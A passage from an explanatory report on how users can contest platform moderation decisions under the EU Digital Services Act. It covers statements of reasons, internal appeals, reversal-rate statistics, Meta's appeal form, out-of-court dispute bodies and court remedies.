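"Over-removal" has two meanings in this dispute. The committee's documents concern wider rules, under which a platform bans more lawful speech but may apply the ban accurately. The threshold argument concerns wrongful removals. The DSA could easily have caused one without the other. An effect on the rules seems more likely on the evidence so far, since at least one document describes it. The case for an effect on errors rests on a theoretical incentive, much of which dates from 2000, and new duties work against that incentive.

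A proper test of the DSA's effect would compare the share of wrongful removals in random samples from the same platform, before and after August 2023, inside and outside the EU. No platform appears to have published such samples. Even with them, the comparison would be difficult. If TikTok did rewrite its rules worldwide because of the DSA, the law also affected users outside the EU, so removals there can't be used to estimate what would have happened without it.

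## Appealing to the platform

The DSA gives users a free way to contest platforms' decisions. Article 17 requires hosts of any size to explain a restriction. Article 20 requires online platforms, meaning services that spread users' posts to the public, to reconsider the restriction when the user complains, but it exempts micro and small companies.

### What the explanation must contain

The platform must send the explanation, called a statement of reasons, no later than the moment the restriction takes effect. The duty covers removals, demotions, account suspensions and cuts to the money a user earns from posts. The statement must include:

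- what the platform did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
- the facts it relied on, and whether it acted on someone's notice or on its own initiative
- whether software found the content or took the decision
- the law or term of service that it applied, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

Someone planning an appeal most needs to know which rule the platform applied, because they can't argue that a post fits an exception without knowing the rule. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes a reference to the law or the platform's terms as a required part of the statement of reasons.

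Platforms often fall short of this. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that Meta often tells suspended users only that they broke a guideline, without saying which one. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found in May 2026 that he had lost two Instagram accounts, one for a podcast and one for a business that rents equipment to queer and trans artists. Meta had suspended them because they were linked to his Facebook account, which it had already taken down. He says Meta's email gave no specific reason for taking down the Facebook account. Meta told netzpolitik.org that it gives reasons as the DSA requires.

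German users more widely seem to have the same trouble. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) reports that Germany's Digital Services Coordinator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about restrictions without adequate reasons. The regulator opened 26 proceedings.

A host does not have to explain a removal if it has no contact details for the user, if it is carrying out an official order to remove the content, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material (spam). The spam exception is a problem for users whom software mistakes for spammers. On the wording of the Act, the platform must still give them an explanation, but it won't know this if it hasn't recognized the mistake.

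### Making the complaint

A user has at least six months to complain. The period starts on the day the platform informs the user of the decision, so there is a good argument that it never starts if the platform demotes content without telling the user.

Under Article 20(4), the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint contains sufficient grounds to consider that the content was neither illegal nor against the terms, or that the user's conduct did not warrant the measure. A complaint is therefore strongest when it argues one of these grounds and supports it with facts that the software or a hurried moderator could have missed. In the breast cancer case, the user could have quoted the exception in Facebook's Community Standards and pointed to the Portuguese heading at the top of the image. In the Argentine case, the user could have explained that the flagged image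 was the second of eight and that the slurs in it served to criticise the government.

Someone who broke a rule can still argue that the penalty was excessive, for instance that one bad post did not justify closing an account with years of work on it. If the statement of reasons named no rule, the complaint should say so. The omission breaches Article 17, although it does not by itself oblige the platform to restore anything. It is sensible to save a copy of the post and the platform's message before complaining, since a suspended user may lose access to both.

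The platform must answer with a reasoned decision and tell the user about the independent dispute bodies that can review it. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner but sets no deadline in days. This is a weakness because a correct reversal can come too late, as it did for the Brazilian user whose post returned after the October campaign ended.

### People whose reports the platform rejected

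Under Article 20, someone who reports a post as illegal can use the same procedure if the platform leaves it up, and the platform must handle that complaint with the same care as one about a removal. It must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to consider its refusal to act unfounded. If Meta had rejected a report of the Polish post about curtains "that hang themselves", the user who reported it could have explained its coded meaning in a complaint.

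Under the DSA, a user whose post is removed can complain whether the platform relied on the law or on its own terms, but a person who reports a post can complain only after submitting a "notice", which under Article 16 is a report of illegal content. Someone who reports only a breach of the platform's terms therefore probably cannot demand a review under the Act. In this respect the Act does more for speakers than for people who want something removed, contrary to what its critics suggest.

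### Who has to decide

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires suitably qualified people to supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, which may not be made solely by automated means. Software alone may still make the initial decision to remove a post. The Act already applied to Instagram in November 2023, so if the user who posted the Al-Shifa video had been in the EU, Meta would have broken this rule by letting software alone reject the appeal.

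The wording does not specify how much the person has to do. "Supervision" could mean a manager watching a dashboard, whereas "not solely" suggests that someone contributes to each decision. The difference matters more now that language models have begun to decide appeals.

EU privacy law has a more developed test for automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone. It can apply to the first decision as well as the appeal, and to the small platforms exempt from Article 20 of the Digital Services Act. But it protects only individuals, so a company that loses its page cannot rely on it.

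The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, has issued draft guidance on how this fits with the DSA. It explains that a token human check does not count, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome (EDPB, 2025). Even then, the decision remains solely automated if the reviewer "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation, a phrase from a 2023 Court of Justice ruling. A moderator who spends a few seconds confirming what a classifier suggested would probably fail this test.

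Under older guidance that the draft relies on, an effect is significant if it can substantially change someone's circumstances, be long-lasting or permanent, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Camille Hanson's loss of the account on which she had built her teaching business would presumably qualify, but the removal of a single comment usually would not.

Google (2025) objected that the threshold was unclear, since the draft guidelines suggested that even showing someone a particular advert could be significant. Meta argued that the guidelines would require human review "at an operationally impossible scale" and conflict with the DSA's requirement to respond swiftly to illegal content. Meta has a point about first decisions, because large platforms make billions of them.

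The EDPB largely met this objection in its final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September. Article 22 has an exception for automated decisions that EU or national law authorises, if that law also provides suitable safeguards. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) says that in the final text it recognises content moderation as being of substantial public interest and accepts that the DSA provides such safeguards. A platform can therefore let software act on a notice even when the consequences are serious. But the explanation and the appeal are among the main safeguards the DSA offers, so if staff merely approve whatever the software proposes on appeal, the case for letting software take the first decision is weaker too.

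Recognizing a public interest also matters for sensitive data. The GDPR forbids solely automated decisions based on sensitive information, such as a person's health, sexual orientation or political opinions, unless the person explicitly consents or there are reasons of substantial public interest. Posts about breast cancer or the lives of older lesbians can easily contain such information.

It is less clear how far the exception extends beyond notices of illegal content. The EDPB made this change in its section on those notices, but platforms make nearly all their decisions under their own terms. In the draft, the EDPB told platforms to check whether an exception applied to searches they carry out on their own initiative. A platform might instead rely on the exception for decisions necessary to perform a contract, but the GDPR then gives the user an express right to human intervention.

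A complaint under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act does not replace GDPR rights, so a user with a serious case can pursue both. Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the platform must also provide meaningful information about the logic of the automated decision. Suspended users also keep the right to obtain their personal data in a reusable form, known as data portability. For someone who has lost a business account, that could be the quickest way to recover years of posts.

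### How often platforms reverse their decisions

Users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through internal complaints in the DSA's first two years. Platforms reversed around 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million, according to Commission figures summarised in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

A common reporting template has made platforms easier to compare since July 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the figures that very large services reported for the second half of 2025. The table shows some of these figures, with those for Meta's two services added together.

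| Service | Internal complaints | Reversed in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not reported |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | About 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Services that reported outcomes reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39 percent. This is higher than the two-year figure of 30 percent, but it does not show that reversals have become more common. Including Google Search's complaints in the total lowers the rate to 28 percent, so a difference in what was counted could explain the whole gap.

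The number of complaints has probably grown. TikTok and Meta together reported about 30.7 million complaints, compared with the 16 million challenges the Commission counted for them a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from the new template, under which more things could count as complaints.

If a platform reverses 40 percent of the decisions users appeal, the share of all its removals that were wrong may be higher or lower than 40 percent.

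| Platform | Wrongful removals | Appeals against wrongful removals | Appeals against correct removals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor first decisions | 400,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 40% |
| Selective appeals | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Generous review | 50,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 40,000 | 40% |

The platform with poor first decisions gets 40 percent of its removals wrong. One user in ten appeals, whether or not the removal was correct, and the reviewers make no mistakes. The platform with selective appeals gets 5 percent of its removals wrong, but 40 percent of the wronged users appeal, compared with about 3 percent of the others. The generous platform also gets 5 percent wrong, and one user in ten appeals, but its reviewers restore 35,000 posts that broke the rules along with the 5,000 that did not. Someone who saw only the reversal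 rates could not tell these platforms apart, although the first makes eight times as many wrongful removals as either of the others.

Appeals are probably somewhat selective, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. Platforms may also review appeals generously, because restoring a borderline post pleases the user and closes the complaint. On shopping sites, the appeal may also change the facts. If a seller sends in a missing safety certificate after a removal, the platform may have been right both to remove the listing and to restore it. This explanation is a guess, but without it or a similar one, SHEIN's 93.5 percent reversal rate would suggest that nearly all the removals sellers contested were wrong.

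Low reversal rates are just as ambiguous. YouTube's 9.6 percent could reflect accurate removals, harsh reviewers or many hopeless complaints. There is some evidence for the last explanation. Article 23 requires platforms to stop handling complaints, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. YouTube imposed 1.5 million such suspensions in the half-year, more than 90 percent of the total across all very large platforms. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, so reviewers who wrongly rejected good complaints would also produce few reversals and many suspensions.

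The very large platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded notices, compared with 1.65 million for unfounded complaints. Perhaps people send fewer unfounded notices, but regulators should still find out why platforms police people who contest their decisions so much more heavily than people who ask them to remove content.

Maynard's totals also do not separate complaints about removals from complaints about rejected reports, so a reversal may mean that a platform took down a post it had originally left up. Reversal rates exclude mistakes that nobody appealed, so where the reviewers are right, the number of reversals is only a minimum for the number of errors.

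### Meta's appeal form

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). For example, someone whose Facebook page Meta had blocked could not attach a document to prove that the page was theirs. heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* reports that Commission officials said they had received "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms.

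A platform's duty to reverse a decision depends on whether the complaint contains sufficient grounds, and a complaint made by pressing a button contains none. This defect undermined most of the procedure. Meta nevertheless reversed about 5.5 million decisions on the two services in the second half of 2025, so it could evidently find many mistakes without an explanation from the user. Users most needed to explain posts that depended on context, such as a reclaimed slur or one image from a longer poem.

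On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding under the DSA. Meta has four months to add a text box in which users can explain their complaint and to let them attach up to three files, and the Commission will monitor compliance (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). By the end of that period, the DSA will have applied to Facebook and Instagram for about three and a half years.

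The same commitments cover missed harms in somewhat more detail. Reporting illegal content used to take 11 to 20 clicks, and users will now reach the reporting tool within two. Meta will fill in the web address and the name of a signed-in user automatically, and offer common categories such as fraud instead of demanding a legal explanation. It will also remove manipulative language, such as prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting. It will separate reports of illegal content from reports about its own terms, which should help people know whether they have submitted a notice and so gained the right to complain.

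Meta avoided a fine by making these commitments. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, the Commission said that closing this part of the case does not mean it found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission can open new proceedings, but it currently has none open on Meta's content moderation or complaint procedures. Other parts of the investigation continue, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content.

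A better form will help only if someone competent reads it. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship. She documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries, and told Ströbele Romero that account holders say their attempts to get redress under the DSA have largely failed. She wants Meta to say who will check the evidence and what part automation will play, and the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

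When Soza Martínez followed the link to appeal, he saw a message saying that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any. An appeal by PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, did not work either, and Meta permanently disabled its Instagram account after a few months. Its founder, Ann Austin, paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to human support, only to reach a person. She reached someone once, but that person could not help. Meta said in March 2026 that people would keep a central role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, but it did not answer when Ströbele Romero later asked whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals.

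Scale is a weaker excuse for appeals than for first decisions. Facebook and Instagram received 15.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, or about 83,000 a day. If a reviewer spent three minutes on each, Meta would need around 520 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At ten minutes each, to allow time to read an explanation and open the files, it would need about 1,700. That would be expensive but possible for a company of Meta's size, and Meta could reduce the cost by making fewer mistakes.

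## Taking a removal to a dispute body or a court

A user who loses an internal complaint, or never gets an answer to one, can go to a dispute body or to court. A dispute body is an independent organisation that reviews moderation decisions under Article 21 of the DSA. It is usually free for the user, but it cannot force the platform to follow its ruling. A user who wants a binding ruling has to bring a lawsuit, and going to a dispute body first does not take away the right to sue.

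### How a dispute body handles a case

National regulators certify the bodies. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the conditions: a body must be independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise, follow clear public rules, and pay its members in a way that does not depend on who wins. A certificate lasts up to five years and is valid throughout the EU, though it may cover only certain platforms, subjects or languages. The user chooses which body to go to. The Commission listed nine in April 2026, and Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, counted eleven by September.

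Appeals Centre Europe, certified in Ireland, has one of the largest caseloads. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes its procedure:

1. The user fills in a short online form.
2. Staff check that the case is eligible. The Centre covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but not copyright, impersonation, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material.
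3. The Centre asks the platform for the post. If the platform closed an account, the Centre asks for the last post that led to the closure.
4. Reviewers decide whether the platform applied its own rules correctly, taking human rights into account.
5. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user anyway. This is a default decision. If the dispute is about a post that is still up, reviewers may instead follow the user's link and judge it themselves.

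The DSA gives a dispute body 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is highly complex. The Centre took 65 days on average. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with blurred nipples, which Meta's rules allow. The Centre ruled for the photographer, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

Platforms must pay a dispute body's fees in most circumstances, according to CCIA's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), a paper from a technology industry association. A body may charge the user a nominal fee. According to Cullen International's *Digital Services Act certification process for out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), the platform must refund that fee and the user's reasonable expenses if the user wins. A user who loses pays only their own fee, unless they acted in bad faith. It is unclear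 whether "reasonable expenses" include a lawyer's bill.

### Which decisions a body can review

Article 21 covers decisions a platform took because a user's "information" was illegal or broke the platform's terms. "Information" means almost anything a user shares, such as a post or a profile picture. Platforms often reply that they acted on the user's behaviour instead, and that no dispute exists. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by ten dispute bodies, reports that this argument has excluded thousands of cases.

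Dispute bodies accept a platform's argument that it closed an account for behaviour, and that the closure is therefore not open to review, in cases of phishing, malware or logging in from a blocked device. They reject it when the platform closed the account after several strikes, because each strike rests on a particular post. They seem clearly right to reject it. Otherwise, a platform would face review for wrongly removing one post but could avoid review by wrongly removing five and then closing the account.

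Even under their own interpretation of the rules, dispute bodies cannot review some wrongful suspensions. If Meta had suspended a group in the EU for the reason it gave in the No Kings case, that an AI tool was reading in bursts, a dispute body would probably have had to decline the case.

Some platforms also refuse to discuss restrictions that have expired. The ODS Network describes a user who posted about a candidate six days before an election. The platform took the post down the next day and put it back two days after the vote. When the user went to a dispute body, the platform answered that the restriction had ended and nothing remained to dispute. The Network objects that accepting this answer would reward platforms for using short restrictions, and that a strike can outlast the restriction it came with. The Network's position seems stronger, because Article 20 refers to decisions without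 specifying whether they must still be in force.

The rules are also unclear on whether people who reported a post only as a breach of the platform's terms can bring a dispute. The wording of Article 20 seems to exclude them, but the ODS Network points to Recital 58 of the DSA, which includes them. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. In practice the dispute bodies follow the wider reading, and Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind in a year. The Network also wants the bodies to be able to act when a platform never answers a report.

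### What the bodies have found

From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made more than 10,200 decisions, and 72 percent of them were default decisions. It saw the content in the remaining cases, just over 2,900, and overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of them.

| What the user disputed | Default decisions | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned after seeing the content |
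|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the user's content | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Roughly 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

(The figure of 5,000 is what remains of the total after subtracting the other two groups.)

Because so many cases went unseen, the percentages do not describe even the Centre's own caseload. It ruled on nearly 1,800 removals and found about 306 of them wrongful after looking at them. The total share of wrongful removals could be anywhere from about 17 percent, if every removal it could not look at was correct, to about 84 percent, if every one of those was wrongful. For suspensions, the range is about 1 percent to 98 percent, so the actual share is unknown. The 35 percent may mean that platforms take more care over closing accounts, or that they find it easier to produce the post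 when the violation was obvious.

The figures are even less useful as error rates for a whole platform. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received about 30.7 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025, while the Centre received fewer than 12,000 eligible disputes about those platforms in a full year. The people who brought those disputes had to know that the Centre existed and care enough to write to it, and they presumably thought they had a good case.

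Organisations that submit disputes in bulk also affect the results. Three groups that campaign against hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, account for more than 1,000 of the cases about content left up, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68 percent of them. Without those cases, the overturn rate for content left up would fall from 63 percent to a little under 60. So the rates of 63 and 52 percent don't show that platforms miss harms more often than they wrongly remove posts.

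It is more informative to compare disputes over removals with disputes over decisions to leave content up under the same rule. Under the rules on restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, the Centre overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed and none of the 19 decisions to leave content up. For hate speech, it overturned 45 percent of removals and 70 percent of decisions to leave content up. This pattern would be expected if platforms were too strict about restricted goods and too lax about hate speech. The samples are small and self-selected, so this is only a hint, but a platform could easily check it on a random sample of its own decisions.

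Other bodies also tend to find for the user. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares several bodies' reports on 2025. Eder and Russo work for one of those bodies, User Rights in Berlin. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded, but that figure includes cases where the platform did not provide the necessary information. Where User Rights did a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1 percent of the time.

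The smaller bodies mostly report on how cases proceed. The Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia concluded 165 cases, and in 16 of them the platform corrected its decision at the outset. At User Rights, platforms did this in 35.8 percent of completed cases, with rates ranging from about 2 percent at one platform to more than half at another. Austria's RTR reports that the platforms' complicated registration process held up about 44 percent of its admissible cases. Hungary's body most often recommended restoring the content or account, or lifting the restriction.

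The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 percent of closed cases. The gap between 52, 59 and 72 percent could come from different mixes of cases, or from some bodies being stricter with platforms than others. Users choose the body, so they have a reason to prefer one that often rules for users. Giving two bodies the same hundred posts would be a fairly easy way to test whether one is stricter, but there is no sign that anyone has done so.

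### Why platforms withhold content

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta sent it the content in fewer than 100 of them, or about 2 percent. User Rights had similar trouble with restricted content. Where it expected the platform to supply the post, it decided 66 percent of cases on the basis that information was missing, and nearly all of those decisions favoured the user.

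When platforms don't send Appeals Centre Europe a disputed post, they sometimes say they cannot find it, although the Centre says the user has supplied all the details the platforms had agreed were necessary. They also worry that sharing other people's comments, or the rest of a thread, would breach privacy law. YouTube sent the Centre no original content in its first reporting period. According to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a spokesperson said that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first posts.

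The privacy objection has some merit because dispute bodies are private organisations and a thread can contain a lot of personal data. The ODS Network replies that the GDPR allows sharing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation, and that Article 21 creates such an obligation by requiring platforms to engage in good faith. It has proposed a standard list of what platforms should send for each type of case. The YouTube agreement suggests the parties can solve this problem when they want to.

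A platform's claim that it cannot find the post is harder to accept in suspension cases, because the platform needs the same post for its statement of reasons and for any internal complaint. If it cannot find the post a few weeks later, it may not have handled either properly. The cause may also be innocent, such as old systems that do not share data or an account that the platform has since deleted.

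A default decision does little to discourage any of this. The platform owes the same kind of fee whether or not it sends the content, and it may ignore the ruling. A platform that expects to lose may do better by sending nothing, because it then avoids a reasoned finding that it was wrong. The user wins formally but usually gets nothing else. Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, acknowledges in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that frustrated users write to the Centre every week. Hughes argues that Article 21 is largely working as intended for harmful content that platforms leave up, but that platforms must try harder on suspensions.

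### Whether platforms follow the rulings

Compliance varies widely between platforms. User Rights found that platforms ended up treating the content as it had recommended 64.9 percent of the time, including cases in which it agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90 percent for TikTok and around 13 percent for Meta. User Rights also found that complainants eventually got what they wanted 69 percent of the time at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and below 7 percent at Meta.

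Appeals Centre Europe cannot calculate such a rate because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did after its rulings. It knows of some successes, including a ruling that TikTok said it had implemented for a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech. But among more than 1,000 rulings in cases from the three campaign groups, the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the system with 50 proceedings before four bodies. It warned that without clear standards and consistent monitoring of platforms, the DSA risks failing to protect users from digital violence.

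Hughes argues that dispute bodies' rulings matter even though they are not binding, because they push platforms to reconsider and show where moderation repeatedly goes wrong. The ODS Network wants platforms to be required to tell the dispute body whether they will comply, to give specific reasons if they refuse, and to comply unless they have a compelling reason not to, such as a clear error in the ruling.

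A duty to answer seems a fair reading of "good faith" and would place little burden on platforms. The presumption that they must comply is more doubtful. EU lawmakers deliberately made the rulings non-binding, partly because critics feared a private court system. The Network proposes that "mere disagreement" should never be a sufficient reason to refuse, which would make the rulings binding in practice. The presumption is weakest for default decisions, where the body has not seen the post and does not know whether it broke the rules.

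Platforms must publish the number of disputes, their outcomes, the median time to resolve them and the share of rulings they implemented. These reports should provide better figures, which could be compared with the dispute bodies' own reports.

### The dispute over fees

Sullivan and colleagues work with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an association of online platforms. They argue that free filing rewards the number of disputes over their quality.

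In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played a game that imitated content moderation. Letting complainants take a decision to an outside body made the platform's decisions more accurate. Complainants had to pay a fee that was "not negligible". If they won, they got it back and the platform paid the body, so a complainant with a weak case risked losing money. The Commission put this model in its 2020 draft of the DSA, but the final text made the user's fee nominal and optional.

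Competition then pushed down the fees users pay, because users choose the body and one that charges them is at a disadvantage. Appeals Centre Europe announced a fee of 5 euros but never collected it, Italy's body dropped a fee of 10 euros, and Hungary's regulator cut its body's fee from about 10 euros to zero in March 2026. The bodies depend on payments from platforms, so they earn more by deciding more disputes, and they bill for default decisions too.

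The ODS Network replies that its members see no worrying pattern of abuse, and that filing many disputes is not abusive in itself. The published figures offer some support for this. Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights each turn away about half of the disputes they receive, and the Centre sided with the platform in 41 percent of the cases it could review. A body that only wanted fees would presumably accept more disputes, although it might well still side with platforms, since it earns the same whoever wins.

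The experiment is also weaker evidence against the present system than it first appears, because its rulings were binding and a complainant who paid and won could be sure of a result. Charging even 10 euros for a ruling that Meta will probably ignore would deter many people with good cases. A refundable fee makes more sense once platforms supply the content and usually comply. Until then, platforms can limit what they spend on default decisions by sending the posts to the dispute body. Sullivan and colleagues are right that someone should study this properly.

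### The Commission's study

The European Commission ordered an external study of the mechanism in 2025 and published it on 13 November 2026. According to the *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, the mechanism works and is developing, but its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, systems that work together, and good faith on both sides. The study is based on legal analysis and consultations with dispute bodies, platforms and national regulators, and does not assess whether any platform has broken the law.

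The study's general recommendations are for platforms and dispute bodies to converge on best practices, cooperate in a structured way and publish more about what they do. It also proposes measures for the bodies, platforms and regulators on five problems: which decisions are eligible, how platforms share case information, how platforms tell users about the bodies, fees, and the implementation of rulings.

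Users cannot exercise their right to go to a dispute body if they do not know about it. The ODS Network describes a platform that mentions dispute bodies only behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". TikTok told the Network in August 2025 that it expected to improve its information by the end of the year, but did not reply to a reminder in December.

Best practices should help with practical problems, such as giving each moderation decision a reference number that both sides can use. They will help less where a platform believes it has no obligations to the dispute body. Whether a ban for repeated strikes falls under Article 21 is a legal question that the two sides have discussed at length without agreeing, so a regulator or a court will have to answer it. The Commission held a workshop on Article 21 with the largest platforms and national regulators in October 2026. In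 December it began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the whole Act that will include dispute settlement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

### What a court can do

A judge can order a platform to restore a post or an account and impose a penalty for each day it fails to do so. A judge can also forbid the platform from removing the same post again, strike down an unfair contract term, order the platform to hand over data, and award compensation. Dispute bodies have none of these powers. In an urgent case, such as the removal of a post about an election, a court can make an interim order within days or weeks, long before a dispute body's 90-day deadline.

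Most claims rest on the contract between the user and the platform. In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided two cases brought by users after Facebook deleted their posts about migrants as hate speech. The court accepted that Facebook may forbid speech that the law allows, but held that its terms on deleting posts and blocking accounts were invalid because they lacked procedural safeguards. Facebook had to commit itself to telling users about a deletion, at least afterwards, and about a planned suspension in advance, and to giving reasons, letting the user respond and then deciding again. Without valid terms, Facebook had no right to delete the posts and had to restore them.

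These users won without having to show that their posts complied with the hate speech rule. The rulings were therefore useful to anyone whose post was borderline, but the courts did not find that the platform had misclassified the posts. A platform could comply by rewriting its terms and then delete the same kind of post again. The DSA has since made explanations and appeals compulsory across the EU, so users probably win fewer cases with this argument than they used to.

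*Mekić v X*, decided by the Amsterdam District Court in July 2024, concerned a software error. In October 2023, X restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account after its software wrongly linked one of his posts to child sexual abuse material. The post criticised an EU proposal to combat such material. In one judgment, the court found that X had broken its contract with Mekić, a paying subscriber, had relied on an unfair term, and had breached the DSA by giving him a vague explanation and no effective way to contact it. In a second judgment, the court held that the restriction was a solely automated decision with a significant effect on him under Article 22 of the GDPR, and ordered X to explain the decision.

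X had lifted the restriction by the time of the judgments, but the court ruled anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a dispute disappears when a restriction ends, although the court was not interpreting Article 21. The case also shows that a court can make a platform explain why it acted, which helps someone who does not know the reason.

The financial reward was only a small part of a subscription fee. Compensation under Article 54 of the DSA also depends on proving a loss. Camille Hanson could point to lost income from her teaching business, but most people who lose a post have no financial loss to prove and would need a court to compensate them for distress or for being silenced. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the GDPR allows compensation for non-material harm with no minimum level of seriousness, if the claimant proves the harm. It could read Article 54 the same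 way.

Courts have begun to apply other parts of the DSA in private lawsuits. In October 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won an order from an Amsterdam judge requiring Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed not based on profiling, and to preserve that choice. The case did not concern removals, and the summary ruling does not bind other courts. Still, it suggests that Dutch judges are willing to enforce the Act against a very large platform without waiting for the Commission.

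British users have no equivalent of Article 21. The Online Safety Act does require platforms to tell users that they can sue for breach of contract if the platform removes content or suspends them in breach of its own terms.

### What remains unsettled about private lawsuits

It is an open question whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court alongside the Commission. Peers noted in February 2026 that case law had also not yet settled how the Act relates to national laws on the same subjects.

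There is a good argument that individuals can sue. EU regulations apply directly, and in *Muñoz* (2002) the Court of Justice let a fruit trader sue a competitor for breaching an EU regulation on quality standards. Article 54 would also make little sense if courts could not decide whether a platform had breached the Act. The argument against is that judges in 27 countries could reach different conclusions about the same moderation system while the Commission is still investigating it. That argument is more persuasive for duties to manage systemic risks, which the Act leaves to the Commission, than for a user's own right to an explanation or an appeal.

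Even if users can sue, what they can ask for is uncertain. A court might treat one wrongful removal as a breach of Article 14(4), or it might ask only whether the platform's general process was careful. It is also unclear whether a user can sue a platform for refusing to cooperate with a dispute body, or how much weight a judge would give the body's ruling. A reasoned ruling should help as an expert opinion, but a default decision would show little more than that the platform sent nothing.

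| | Dispute body | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe; legal limit of 90 days, or 180 for highly complex cases | Days or weeks for an interim order; about nine months from restriction to judgment for Mekić; often years with appeals |
| Cost to the user | Currently nothing | Court fees and usually a lawyer, with a risk of having to pay some of the platform's costs |
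| Binding force | None | Binding, with penalties for disobedience |
| Evidence | A short form and whatever the platform chooses to send; if it sends nothing, the user may win by default | The user must prove the claim and any loss, but the judge can order the platform to disclose data |

For a single post on TikTok, a dispute body is the obvious choice, since it is free and TikTok usually complies. Someone who has lost a business account on Instagram has much worse odds with a dispute body, and will most likely get a default decision that Meta does not carry out. If the account was valuable enough, it makes sense to talk to a lawyer early and check where to sue. Consumers can generally sue in their home country, but people who use an account for business may have to go to the courts named in the platform's terms.

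## Reading the error rates that platforms publish

Someone contesting a removal needs to show only that one decision was wrong, but estimating how often a platform makes such mistakes has to start with the platform's own figures, because outsiders rarely see both the posts and the decisions. EU law requires platforms to publish error figures for their automated tools, and the largest platforms have used a common format since February 2026.

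### What platforms must publish

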